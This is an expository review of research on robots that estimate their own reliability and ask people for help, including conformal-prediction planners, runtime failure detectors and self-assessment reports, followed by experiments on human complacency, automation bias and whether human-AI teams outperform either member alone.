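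For a task with several steps, Ren and colleagues score each calibration case by its worst step. The resulting threshold covers the whole sequence, avoiding the steep decline that comes from multiplying the success rates of separate steps.

### What the guarantee covers

Ren and colleagues prove that the robot and its helper will complete at least the chosen share of tasks if three assumptions hold:

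- New cases come from the same distribution as the calibration cases, meaning the same mix of rooms, objects and instructions.
- The person always gives the right answer when asked.
- The description of the scene is correct, and the robot can carry out the action it selects.

A calibration set can also be unrepresentative by chance. The researchers used 400 cases and added a safety margin so that the guarantee would hold for 99 percent of the sets they might have drawn. For a target of 85 percent, this means calibrating for about 89 percent. Labelling 400 cases took about an hour and a half for single-step tasks and four hours for longer ones.

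The guarantee applies to all tasks together, including those where the person helped, but not separately to the tasks that the robot does without asking. In the nine-case example, the model once gave the correct action a confidence of only 0.10. If it had given a wrong action 0.85 in that case, the robot would have carried out that action without asking.

### Success and help rates

The researchers tested KnowNo on real robots. One sorted toy food according to a simulated person's tastes, though it had been told only some of them. Another handled objects in an office kitchen.

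| Test | Target | Correct plans | Completed tasks | Requests for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food, KnowNo | 75% | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps, 92% of trials |
| Sorting food, no help | None | 41% | 38% | None |
| Kitchen, KnowNo | 85% | 87% | 76% | 67% of trials |
| Kitchen, no help | None | 62% | 51% | None |

Help nearly doubled the robot's success rate in sorting, but the robot asked at least once in 92 percent of trials, so the person had to stay available. Ren and colleagues deliberately made the instructions ambiguous, and the robot would presumably ask less if they were clearer. Many of the questions were about what the person wanted, which even a perfectly reliable robot could not have worked out without asking.

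In the kitchen, the robot had a correct plan in 87 percent of trials but completed only 76 percent of the tasks. The difference comes from actions that the robot chose correctly but failed to carry out, and the guarantee assumes that such failures do not happen. The robot acted without help in 33 percent of the kitchen trials, and 13 percent of all plans were wrong. The guarantee allows for the worst case, in which every wrong plan came from a trial without help. The robot's plan would then have been wrong in about two in five of the trials without help.

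KnowNo asked for help less often than a simpler method, which adds options until their combined confidence reaches a target. At the same rate of correct plans in the kitchen, the simpler method asked in 81 percent of trials. The team also replaced the language model with GPT-3.5, which was biased towards the last two letters in the multiple-choice question. The rate of correct plans stayed at 87 percent, but the rate of requests for help rose to 86 percent.

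### Fewer questions, and different kinds of help

In *Introspective Planning*, Liang, Zhang and Fernández Fisac (2024) later guided the language model to reason about its own uncertainty before it chose. They report that combining this with conformal prediction reduced unnecessary questions while keeping the statistical guarantee.

In *CoFineLLM*, Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros (2025) changed the model's training instead. They argue that conformal planners ask for help too often because developers apply the threshold only after training the language model, so training doesn't discourage it from scoring several options above the threshold. Their method adds a penalty only when both the correct action and the highest-scoring wrong one pass the threshold, so the model first learns to score the correct action above it and then to keep wrong ones below. In planning tasks in a simulated grid world,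 the robot asked for help less often than after ordinary training.

Neither change helps a robot that understands the instruction but lacks the skill. Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, deal with this case by having the robot consider several movements before it makes one. A learned simulator predicts the result of each movement, an AI model describes the results in words, and a second query asks which description fits the instruction. The choices include "none of the above". Conformal prediction then leaves a set of choices, and the robot responds in one of three ways:

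- If one movement remains, it carries it out.
- If several choices remain, it asks the person what she meant.
- If only "none of the above" remains, it asks her to take over and show it what to do.

The last two responses take different amounts of a person's time. A person can answer "left or right?" in a second, but guiding a robot arm through an insertion may take minutes. Yuan and colleagues report a 30 percent improvement in ambiguous situations over earlier, uncalibrated methods.

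"None of the above" can result from partial reliability as well as from a hard limit. Suppose the robot considers five movements, and each independently has a 30 percent chance of being good. All five will be bad about 17 percent of the time, and the robot will then ask for a demonstration of something it can already do. Considering twenty movements would reduce this to less than once in a thousand times, but would require more computing.

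### Detecting a failure during a run

A robot can fail even when its plan is sound, for example by dropping a mug. Runtime failure detectors monitor the robot as it works and raise an alarm when something seems to be going wrong, so that the robot can stop or call for help.

Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, built a detector called FAIL-Detect from successful runs alone, because examples of failure are hard to collect and never cover every way a robot can fail. Even in the simple task of putting a square on a peg, one policy let the square slip, left it tilted in several ways or failed to pick it up. FAIL-Detect measures how unusual the camera images, the robot's position or its planned movements are compared with those in successful runs. It raises an alarm when this score passes a threshold, which changes during the run because a view that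 is normal at the start may be a bad sign near the end.

The researchers tested several scores and measured each by its *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of failures it detected and the share of successes it didn't flag. Guessing gives 50 percent. The best score in each setting averaged about 76 percent in simulation and 74 percent on real robots that folded a towel or cleaned up a spill. These figures somewhat overstate the accuracy a user can expect, because a user has to choose a score before knowing which will do best.

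Balanced accuracy does not give the number of false alarms. Suppose a detector catches 76 percent of failures and wrongly flags 24 percent of successes, and the robot fails in 10 percent of runs. In 1,000 runs, the detector raises 76 correct alarms and 216 false ones. A person who checks only the flagged runs reviews 292 instead of all 1,000, but she finds nothing wrong in about three-quarters of them and misses 24 failures. With a stricter threshold, the detector would raise fewer false alarms but miss more failures.

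Alarms must also come early enough to be useful. In Xu and colleagues' tests, an older method that compares 256 possible movements at every step took 1.45 seconds per step and usually raised the alarm after a successful run would have finished. Their preferred score took about 0.04 seconds per step and often rose at the moment of a visible mishap, such as a hammer falling as one arm passed it to the other.

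*SAFE* (2025) describes a failure detector for *vision-language-action models*, general-purpose robot policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. These models succeed in 80 to 90 percent of attempts at tasks they were trained on but only 30 to 60 percent at new ones, so a detector is most useful on tasks for which nobody has collected examples. The detector uses the model's internal values just before they are converted into movements. The researchers found that these values fell into a similar region whenever the robot was failing, even in different tasks. They trained a small network on successful and failed runs to recognise this pattern.

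The scores below measure how well the detector ranks runs. A score of 100 means every failed run gets a higher warning score than every successful one, and 50 is no better than chance. The first three rows are averages over four combinations of model and simulator. The last row covers only two of the four, because the method does not apply to the others.

| Detector | Familiar tasks | Unseen tasks |
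|---|---|---|
| SAFE, simpler network | 81 | 78 |
| SAFE, network with memory | 82 | 77 |
| Best alternative on unseen tasks | 81 | 74 |
| Confidence in the chosen movements, four versions | 48 to 56 | 54 to 62 |

As the last row shows, the probability that the model gave to its own movements was almost useless as a warning, although other signals inside the same model were fairly informative. A robot's stated confidence can mislead when used directly, because the robot may be unsure which of several good grasps to use or certain about a bad one.

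SAFE also sets its threshold by conformal prediction, but unlike KnowNo's guarantee, its guarantee only limits how often a successful run will trigger an alarm. It doesn't cover how many failures the detector will catch. The researchers calibrate the threshold on familiar tasks, so on unseen tasks the false-alarm rate can be measured but is not guaranteed to stay within the limit.

Three 2026 papers continue this work. *VLA-FAIL* covers models adapted to particular tasks. *FailureSpot* aims to find the moment of failure from few human labels, whereas SAFE learns only whether a whole run failed. *ReAP* predicts the risk of the robot's next action rather than recognising failures in images.

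### Telling people how well the robot expects to do

An accurate estimate doesn't help if the person ignores or misreads it. *Metrics for Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment and Communication of Proficiency in Human-Robot Teams* (2022) divides the exchange into four stages: the robot assesses itself, it reports the result, the person interprets the report, and the robot considers the person's intentions and own assessment. The detectors above address only the first stage.

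*Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed, 2022) tested whether a robot's reports on its own proficiency improve people's decisions. In the study, 155 people guided a simulated robot across a map with hidden craters and debris. Falling into a crater ended the task, and debris could knock the robot off course when it drove itself. Participants could drive the robot, let it drive itself or abandon the task. They lost bonus points for each move they made by hand, more for giving up and most for a crash, so they had a reason to let the robot drive itself when it was likely to succeed.

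Before some tasks, the robot reported its confidence in reaching the goal on a five-step scale from "very bad" to "very good". To produce an informed report, it ran 100 simulations of the task. For some participants the reports were random, which imitated a robot that estimates its own ability poorly. Every participant also did some tasks without reports.

Teams crashed significantly less often with informed reports than with none. Participants also gave up more often when they saw a report, so part of the improvement may have come from avoiding hard tasks rather than completing them. Giving up can be the right decision when a robot is expensive to replace. The statistical test treated each person's tasks, about eight in all, as independent, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

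Participants let the robot drive more when it reported high confidence and took over more when it reported low confidence. They tended to do this even when the reports were random. A report therefore strongly influences people whether or not it is accurate, and a robot that wrongly reports "very good" could lead a person to hand over control just before a crash.

Informed reports raised participants' trust ratings only slightly, and the increase was not statistically significant. Trust depended far more on how well the robot drove. However, *‘I’m Confident This Will End Poorly’* (2022), by the same three researchers, reports increased trust, better performance and better choices of control in an online study of a navigation task. The evidence for better decisions is thus more consistent than the evidence for trust, but it comes from one research group and short games in which nobody could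 get hurt.

A report made before the task can also go out of date. In *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* (Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir, 2024), the robot compares what it observes with what it predicted and reassesses itself when the two disagree. To measure surprise, it adds up the probabilities of all outcomes less likely than the one observed. For example, if the robot expects to move one metre, with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, but moves only 80 centimetres, the less likely outcomes have a total probability of about 5 percent. If the designer has set the robot to reassess when this total falls below 10 percent, it runs its simulations again from its current position and sends a new report.

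This saves computing because the robot repeats the simulations only when something unexpected happens. But the new report comes from the same model of the world that has just made a bad prediction. If mud is slowing the robot and the model doesn't include mud, the second estimate may be as wrong as the first. The researchers tested the method in simulated and real navigation, but the part with a human supervisor was only a small demonstration.

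### Learning from corrections

When a person takes over from a robot, their actions show what it should have done. Developers can train the robot's policy on these examples so that it needs less help later. In DAgger, the best-known family of such methods, usually either the person decides when to step in or the robot asks for help when it is very uncertain about its next movement. But the person may not be watching, and uncertainty about movements predicts failure poorly.

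In Yuan and colleagues' 2026 system, the robot asks for a correction only when "none of the above" is the one choice left. They leave the original policy unchanged and train an addition that adjusts the robot's movements, so that learning a correction is less likely to damage existing skills. They report that, in simulation and on a real arm, the robot improved over successive rounds of use and needed less human effort than with earlier methods in which either the person or the robot decided when to intervene.

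This kind of progress tends to slow as a robot becomes more reliable, because it has fewer failures to learn from. A robot that fails in 10 percent of runs produces about 100 failures in 1,000 runs, but only about 10 once its failure rate falls to 1 percent. Corrections also come mostly from cases where the robot asked for help or a person noticed a problem. If the robot is confident enough to put a wool jumper in a hot wash without asking, and nobody notices, it gets no correction and the next version may do the same.

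Each round of training also changes the confidence scores, so the guarantee from a threshold calibrated on the old version no longer applies to the new one. Wang and colleagues therefore recompute their threshold at intervals during training. A team that updates its robot every week would need to collect calibration cases from each new version and have someone label them.

### Confident mistakes in unfamiliar conditions

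A robot needs its reliability estimates most when conditions have changed, which is also when they are least trustworthy. Suppose the robot that misses mugs at dusk mistakes bowls for mugs in poor light with high confidence, so it doesn't ask for help. With help on other tasks, it completes 89 percent of tasks in good light and 50 percent at dusk. If dusk makes up a tenth of the calibration cases, it completes about 85 percent overall and meets an 85 percent target. In winter, when dusk might make up 40 percent of its working time, it completes about 73 percent. The guarantee no longer applies because the mix of cases has changed, and even when it did apply, the robot failed half of its tasks at dusk.

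Experiments show errors in both directions. Xu and colleagues tested FAIL-Detect after crumpling the towel and putting an unfamiliar blue spatula beside it, and after replacing the usual white or grey cleaning towel with a green one. With a threshold set under ordinary conditions, most versions of the detector did worse, and some flagged nearly every run as a failure, including successful ones. The researchers note that many of those successes were slow or jerky, so an alarm was not unreasonable. Too many alarms are usually safer than too few, but a person who hears one on every run learns nothing from it. Setting a new threshold for each condition helped, but this requires successful runs in that condition, which a robot meeting it for the first time doesn't have. In simulation, where the camera was shifted 10 centimetres upwards, the ordinary threshold still worked well.

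Other detectors stop distinguishing failures from successes on unseen tasks. One method in the *SAFE* comparison measured how far the model's internal numbers were from those in earlier successes and failures. In one simulator, it scored 88 on familiar tasks but 53 on unseen ones, barely better than chance, while the simpler SAFE network fell only from 90 to 85. Each of the two simulated robots had only one unseen task, so the exact figures could easily change with other tasks. Still, they show that a detector's performance on familiar tasks can be a very poor guide to how well it works on unseen ones.

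The AI models that judge a robot's options have a similar weakness. Yuan and colleagues found that without calibration, the judging model might choose a faulty movement even when every available movement was faulty. Calibration reduces this problem for situations like those in the calibration set. Wang and colleagues also tested their planner on real robots with tasks and surroundings that differed from those used in calibration, and report that it coped. This is encouraging for those particular changes, but there is no mathematical guarantee that the planner would cope with others.

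One possible remedy is to check the robot's self-assessment with a second model. In *Improving Robot Proficiency Self Assessment via Meta Assessment*, Cao, Crandall and Goodrich trained such a model to predict whether the first model's assessment was right. It separated right assessments from wrong ones very well in a simulated navigation task and a task with a real robot arm, even when the first model was much worse at telling success from failure. But the second model also learns from past cases, so both models can be wrong in an unfamiliar situation.

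A designer can add a check that doesn't depend on the robot's estimate. For example, a light sensor could make the robot ask for help whenever a room is darker than any the team tested it in. The robot might then ask for help with mugs it could have found, and the sensor won't detect the crumpled towel or any other condition the designer didn't think to measure.

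## Experiments on people working with imperfect automation

If a robot fails without asking for help, the person working with it has to notice the failure. They can check everything the robot does, or learn which cases it gets wrong and check only those. Researchers have run experiments on both approaches since the early 1990s. Most of these experiments have used simple tasks on a screen so that the experimenter can decide exactly when the machine fails.

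### Errors that follow a rule

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested whether people find it easier to work with a machine whose errors follow a rule. Workers hired through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, played a game in which objects of various shapes, colours and sizes moved along an assembly line. An AI system recommended labelling each object "defective" or "not defective". The worker could accept the label or press a "compute" button, which always gave the right answer. Workers earned 4 cents for accepting a correct label, lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one and earned nothing for computing, and they saw the result after every choice.

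The game assigned the true labels by a random rule, so workers couldn't learn to judge the objects themselves. They could earn money only by learning when Marvin was wrong. In the simplest condition, Marvin failed on every object with certain features, such as small circles, and on no others, which amounted to a hard capability limit. In the other conditions, an object's features predicted Marvin's errors less well. Each condition had 25 workers.

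The table gives Marvin's error rates in each condition. The last column shows the average amount a worker who knew the pattern could earn per object if Marvin were right 80 percent of the time overall. The bottom row is a hypothetical case for comparison.

| Pattern of errors | Wrong on objects that fit the rule | Wrong on other objects | Best average earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact rule | 100% | 0% | 3.2 cents |
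| Slightly noisy rule | 85% | 0% | 3.1 cents |
| Noisier rule | 70% | 0% | 2.9 cents |
| Errors on both sides | 85% | 15% | 0.9 cents |
| Purely random | 20% | 20% | 0 cents |

In the first three conditions, the share of workers who made the best choice rose with practice and reached 100 percent, though noise made the rule harder to learn. When Marvin also made errors on other objects, the share stayed close to 50 percent.

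Marvin is equally accurate in every row of the table, but its value to the team differs greatly. A worker who knows that it fails on small circles can accept its other labels. If its errors are random, she cannot tell which labels to reject, and she earns nothing on average whether she accepts every label or computes them all herself. For the same reason, a robot that fails only at dusk may be easier to work with than one that misses one mug in ten in any light.

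The fourth condition also gave workers less reason to learn. Accepting an object outside the rule earned 4 cents in the first three conditions but only 1 cent on average in the fourth, so some workers may have decided that the pattern was not worth finding. Bansal and colleagues dropped the lowest-scoring quarter of workers to remove people who weren't trying, so ordinary users would probably learn more slowly than the results suggest. The compute button never failed, whereas a person who overrides a real machine may be wrong.

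People need time to learn when a system fails, even if its failures follow an exact rule. One worker used a version of Marvin that failed on small circles. She first learned to reject small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones, and rejected all small circles consistently only after about 45 rounds. Workers scored lower when the rule had two parts, such as "red squares or small circles", and generally did worse when the objects had more visible features. A hard limit is therefore easiest to work around when it depends on something simple that the person can see.

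### When a more accurate machine makes the team worse

When a developer updates a machine, what its users have learned about its errors can go out of date. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who uses an AI system to predict which patients will return to hospital. The system is 95 percent accurate, and after a year she has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then replaces it with a version that is 98 percent accurate but makes its errors on elderly patients. Because the doctor doesn't know this, she may make wrong decisions about some of them.

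They tested this in the same assembly-line game. Workers played 150 rounds, and after 75 rounds Marvin's accuracy rose from 80 to 85 percent. For one group, Marvin's errors still followed the same rule. For another, the errors became a subset of the old ones, so that Marvin might fail only on small blue squares instead of all blue squares. For a third group, Marvin began to fail on objects it had got right before. Workers in this last group did worse than workers whose Marvin never improved. Updates that introduced no new errors raised team performance.

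The payoffs help explain why the loss occurred so easily. A worker who always knew when to trust Marvin could earn 3.2 cents per object before the update and 3.4 cents after it, so the improvement was worth at most 15 cents over the remaining 75 rounds. Accepting a single wrong label out of habit cost her 16 cents. Performance stabilized again as workers learned the new rule, and over several thousand rounds the better Marvin might have made up for the money lost during relearning, but in medicine, mistakes made during relearning would harm patients.

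Bansal and colleagues measure an update's *compatibility* as the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. They trained programs to predict reoffending, loan defaults and deaths in hospital, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The second version always predicted better, but compatibility was only 40 to 76 percent. Developers can raise compatibility by adding a training penalty for errors on cases the old version got right. A modest penalty reduced accuracy only slightly, but near-complete compatibility could reduce it a good deal.

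### What people learn from seeing errors

*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 577 US adults first watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams. The tool made one, three or five errors, on either the simplest or the most complex diagrams. Participants then bid for the chance to use it on new diagrams, where each success earned them 50 cents.

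The average bid fell only a little as errors increased, from 27 cents after one error to 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. A tool that succeeds nine times in ten is worth 45 cents an attempt, and one that succeeds half the time is worth 25 cents, so the bids fell by 6 cents while the value fell by 20. However, participants had to write their own instructions for the tool, and some may have bid low because they doubted their ability to do so.

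Anthis and colleagues expected errors on simple diagrams to discourage people more than errors on complex ones, because a person would find the simple diagrams easy. Average bids were 23 cents after errors on simple diagrams and 25 cents after errors on complex ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. They suggest that both patterns were equally easy to notice, since the errors always fell at one end of the range of complexity. This would fit the assembly-line results, in which people could work with any pattern that was simple enough. But they proposed the explanation after seeing the data, and they recommend further experiments that vary how easy the pattern is to learn. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) also notes that little earlier research has compared different patterns of AI errors.

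Developers can tell people where a system fails instead of leaving them to find out by trial and error. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) proposes telling users how well a system performs on particular groups of cases, so that they know when to override it. A general warning that doesn't identify the failing cases may also help. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, ran three experiments with medical decisions and concluded that warning people about an AI system's errors and biases made them less likely to adopt its bias.

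Skilled users may also come to understand a machine better through use. In a large online study of a cooperative game, *Mental Models of AI Agents in a Cooperative Game Setting* found that people who won more often estimated the AI player's abilities more accurately. Knowing its abilities may have helped them win, or good players may have been better at judging them.

### Watching for failures while doing something else

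When failures are rare and follow no visible pattern, a person can catch them only by monitoring the machine. Researchers often call poor monitoring of a trusted machine *complacency*. Singh, Tiwari and Singh define automation-induced complacency as an inability to detect an automation malfunction, while some aviation researchers define it as self-satisfaction based on an unjustified belief that all is well. A pilot who misses a faulty gauge because she is busy with the radio is complacent by the first definition but not by the second.

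In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced 'Complacency'* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh asked people to fly a simulated aircraft. Participants kept a marker on target and managed the fuel by hand, while automation monitored the system gauges for malfunctions. The automation sometimes missed a malfunction, which the participant was supposed to notice. The automation's reliability stayed constant for some participants and changed over time for others.

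After about 20 minutes, people using automation with constant reliability were substantially worse at noticing its failures than people using automation with variable reliability. When monitoring was their only task, people detected failures very efficiently regardless of the automation's reliability. This suggests that other tasks competed for their attention, and that people looked at the gauges less when the automation's reliability was constant.

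The automation with constant reliability in this experiment still failed sometimes. People can therefore become complacent about a partially reliable machine if it fails at a steady rate, even after they have seen it fail. A separate experiment by May and colleagues (1993) varied the level of reliability. People noticed more failures when the automation was less reliable, but still fewer than when they did the whole job by hand.

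Real systems usually fail much less often than those in laboratories. Bailey and Scerbo (2007), in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, ran two studies in which participants flew a simulated aircraft by hand and watched several displays for failures. They also tested whether participants would notice a single automation failure over three sessions. They report that realistic levels of reliability severely impaired monitoring, and that monitoring was worse when people had more experience with the system or when the displays required more thought.

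As reliability rose, trust rose and monitoring declined. Bailey's (2004) dissertation on the same theme, *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity*, also found poorer monitoring among people who said they trusted automation more, had more confidence in it and used it more often. These are associations, so trust may have caused people to look less, or people who looked less may have seen fewer failures and therefore trusted the machine more.

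Personality may also matter. A review by MITRE (2021), a US research organisation, describes an experiment in which 40 undergraduates monitored an automated system while managing fuel and tracking a target by hand. Those with high scores on a complacency questionnaire were worse at both monitoring and tracking, which suggests they weren't neglecting the automated system to concentrate on the target. They also scored higher on proneness to boredom, so what looks like misplaced trust in a machine may partly be a more general difficulty with dull tasks.

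Looking away from a reliable machine can also be a reasonable decision. Suppose a check takes five seconds and a missed failure takes an hour to repair. Even if every check catches the failure, checking saves time only when the machine fails more than once in 720 runs. If it fails once in 1,000 runs, the person watching it would save time by not checking. She would be wrong to stop checking if a failure could injure someone, but a manager can't expect her experience with the machine to persuade her to keep watching.

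*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews this research and treats complacency and *automation bias*, the tendency to follow a machine's advice too readily, as overlapping problems in which attention is central. Both depend on the person, the situation and the machine, so a designer can't expect to remove them by choosing more vigilant operators.

### Aids that are too unreliable, and aids that do too much

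In *The Benefits of Imperfect Diagnostic Automation* (2007), Wickens and Dixon combined results from 20 earlier studies of aids that help people detect or diagnose problems. They estimated that an aid had to be right about 70 percent of the time to be useful. Below that level, people tended to do worse with the aid than without it, which implies that they kept using it or spent time and attention on it.

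The 70 percent figure is an average over the tasks in those studies, so a designer can't apply it to every machine. In Bansal and colleagues' game, a mistake costs four times as much as a correct label earns, so accepting every label makes money only if Marvin is right more than 80 percent of the time. If a mistake cost only 4 cents, the same as a correct label earns, the threshold would be 50 percent. The reliability an aid needs also depends on how well people do alone, since an aid that is right 75 percent of the time is little help to someone who is right 95 percent of the time.

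*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) combined 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. With more automation, people performed better and had less work as long as the machine functioned, but when it failed, they performed worse and understood the situation less well. These losses were most likely when automation went beyond helping people interpret information and began to choose actions for them.

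Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often the machine fails. If automation saves one minute on every routine task but makes each failure take an hour longer to sort out, it saves time overall only if fewer than one task in 61 fails. This calculation considers only average time, and in an aircraft, an hour's delay is seldom offset by saving a minute on each of sixty tasks.

### Suggestions that mislead experts

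Experienced people can also make mistakes by following a machine's advice. In *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems* (1997), Smith, McCoy and Layton gave airline pilots and dispatchers a computer tool for rerouting flights around bad weather. Some versions helped the user work out a route, while another suggested one automatically. The automatic planner was brittle because it did not account for uncertainty in the weather forecast, so in some situations it suggested a poor route.

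Pilots and dispatchers who saw the computer suggest a poor route were more likely to choose it than those who had to explore the options themselves. The suggestion also influenced how they assessed the weather. A person who sees the computer's route before examining the map has not yet formed her own view of the storms to compare it with, and may look mainly for reasons to accept it. She then makes errors in the same cases as the computer, even if she would have handled those cases well alone.

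Similar results have come from more recent AI systems. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues compared teams checking whether published social-science results could be reproduced, some without AI, some with AI assistance, and some with AI leading the work. The teams without AI found significantly more major errors than either of the others. AI-assisted teams found on average 0.4 more major errors than AI-led ones, so human involvement helped. But the assistance seems to have made people less likely to find major errors.

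Ohio State News' *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) describes a study that linked inaccurate AI to bad decisions by its users. The researchers argue that organisations should test an algorithm together with the people who will use it, and should include cases where it performs well, moderately and poorly. Testing people only with correct AI output can't show how they will respond to its errors.

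### More autonomy without more coordination

In *Autonomy and Interdependence in Human-Agent-Robot Teams* (2012), Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, who developed Coactive Design, tested their own claim that greater autonomy can make a team worse. They paired people with a software agent in a simulated world to find coloured blocks and deliver them in a set order, and varied how much the agent did on its own.

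More autonomy reduced the work of directing the agent but made its activity harder to follow. For example, an agent that fetches a red block without telling its partner may waste the trip if the partner is already carrying one. The researchers concluded that raising autonomy could eventually lower the team's performance if the design did not also support coordination.

The experiment supports the design method's attention to observability and directability, but the method's developers ran it themselves and used only one simple task. It also doesn't establish that a team with full support for coordination would do best at the highest level of autonomy, or how much of that support would be worth building.

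### Beating the person, and beating the better of the two

Companies that add an AI system to a person's job usually want to know whether the person does better with it, but they should also ask whether the AI would do better alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) examined both questions in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies. They use *human augmentation* for a team that outperforms the person alone, and *synergy* for a team that outperforms both the person and the AI working alone.

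They included 106 experiments from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023, with 370 separate comparisons. Because the experiments measured different things, they converted each difference to a common scale called Hedges' *g*:

*g* = (average of one group − average of the other) / standard deviation,

with a small correction for experiments with few participants. The standard deviation measures how much individual results vary, so a *g* of 1 means that the averages differ by one typical spread.

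Teams did better than people alone, with an average *g* of 0.64. If results follow a bell curve, the average person with AI outperformed about 74 percent of people without it. But teams did worse than the better of the two working alone, with an average *g* of −0.23. On the measures these experiments used, an organisation would usually have done better to use only the person or only the AI, whichever did better alone.

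The result depended strongly on who was better alone. When people outperformed the AI, the team beat both, with a *g* of 0.46. When the AI outperformed people, the team did worse than the AI, with a *g* of −0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same design for several tasks:

| Task | AI alone | Person alone | Together | At least one right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
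| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% | 88% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% | 95% |

The last column shows how often at least one of the two, the person or the AI, would be right if their errors were independent. A team that always chose the better answer would reach that figure. The bird team came close to it, while the hotel team fell well short and would have done better by always following the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at deciding when to trust their own judgement. People judging hotel reviews were right only slightly more often than chance, so they had little basis for overruling the AI.

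Results also depended on the type of task. Teams did worse than their better member when people chose between fixed options (*g* = −0.27). When people created something, such as a text or an image, the average *g* was 0.19. This gain was not statistically significant, partly because it came from only 34 comparisons, but it differed significantly from the result for decisions. Explanations of the AI's advice and displays of its confidence made no significant difference.

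In more than 95 percent of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Only three experiments gave people and AI separate parts of the task in advance. Their average *g* of 0.22 is encouraging but far too uncertain to show that dividing the work is better.

The choice of baseline also makes synergy slightly harder to find. In each experiment, the analysts compared the team with the higher of the person's and the AI's averages. Averages are partly due to chance, and chance is more likely to have raised the higher one than lowered it. This can explain why a team scores slightly below the baseline when the person and the AI are closely matched, but not why it scores far below when the AI is much better.

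### Feedback and practice

*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) argues that most of these experiments gave people little chance to learn. It re-examined the same 74 studies and found that they typically had one session, no practice and no feedback on whether an answer was right, with a median of 30 trials. If an AI system is wrong 20 percent of the time, a person would see only about six errors in 30 trials, and without feedback might not recognise any of them. The worker who learned that Marvin failed on small circles needed about 45 rounds, even with feedback in every round.

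Ten of the 74 studies included conditions with feedback. The results tended to be better there:

| Conditions | Average *g* against the better of the two | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| Feedback | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| Explanations without feedback | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Explanations with feedback | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

Explanations were associated with a clear loss when people had no feedback. Berger and colleagues infer that explanations help only if people can find out whether the AI was right. Otherwise, a convincing explanation may make a wrong answer more believable.

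The evidence for this is tentative. Both averages for conditions with feedback are compatible with no gain, and the average for explanations with feedback is based on only 24 comparisons. None of the studies randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not, so studies with feedback may have differed in other ways. Berger and colleagues checked several such differences and found the same pattern. In the three studies for which they had trial-by-trial data, people learned to follow a better-performing AI only when they had informative signals.

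People in many jobs get worse feedback than participants in laboratory experiments. A radiologist may not learn for a year that she missed a tumour, and a bank that refuses a loan never finds out whether the applicant would have repaid it. Feedback can improve a team only if someone collects the outcomes and reports them soon enough.

### Results with generative AI

Most of the AI systems in the 2024 analysis only classified or predicted things. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. They used AI agents to find the papers, read them and extract the numbers, and they plan to update the results as new studies appear.

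| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 74 | 420 |
| Team against person alone | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Team against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.35 |
| Comparisons with the better of the two | 370 | 171 |

The two sets of studies show much the same pattern, although they hardly overlap and involve different kinds of AI. In 2024, the researchers hoped generative AI would produce more synergy because creative tasks had shown the most promising results, but the newer average shows no sign of this.

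Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons in the new analysis included the AI working alone. The other comparisons can show that people perform better with AI, but not that people and AI together perform better than the AI alone. A company relying only on these comparisons might keep people in a process that would work better without them, or remove people whose contribution nobody had measured.

Teams did better on both measures when people and AI divided the work to some extent. Explanations were associated with larger gains over the person alone, which differs from the 2024 result. Vaccaro and colleagues treat these findings as exploratory, since experiments that divided the work may also have differed in their tasks or participants. As in 2024, people improved more with AI help when the AI was the stronger of the two.

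The same three researchers conducted both analyses, so this is not an independent replication. The automated method could miss studies or misread their numbers. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage themselves and used an AI model from a different family to check more, but they acknowledge that different models may make the same mistakes. They also found signs that small studies with favourable results were over-represented among the comparisons with people alone, so the true gain may be smaller than 0.53.

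### Average teams and individual people

An average can suggest synergy even when no individual achieves it. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) reports an experiment in which people who managed stock with help from a large language model outperformed both people who had only a conventional planning algorithm and a fully automated system. The paper then separates two claims. At the level of the population, the average team beats both the average person and the AI. At the level of an individual *i*, the gain is

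*CEᵢ* = team scoreᵢ − max(own scoreᵢ, AI score).

Suppose the AI scores 70 points alone. Ana scores 90 both alone and with the AI, because she ignores it. Ben scores 40 alone and 70 with the AI, because he copies it. The two teams average 80, which beats the AI's 70 and the people's average of 65 alone. But neither team scores higher than its better member does alone. The average rose because each person relied on whichever was better, their own judgment or the AI's.

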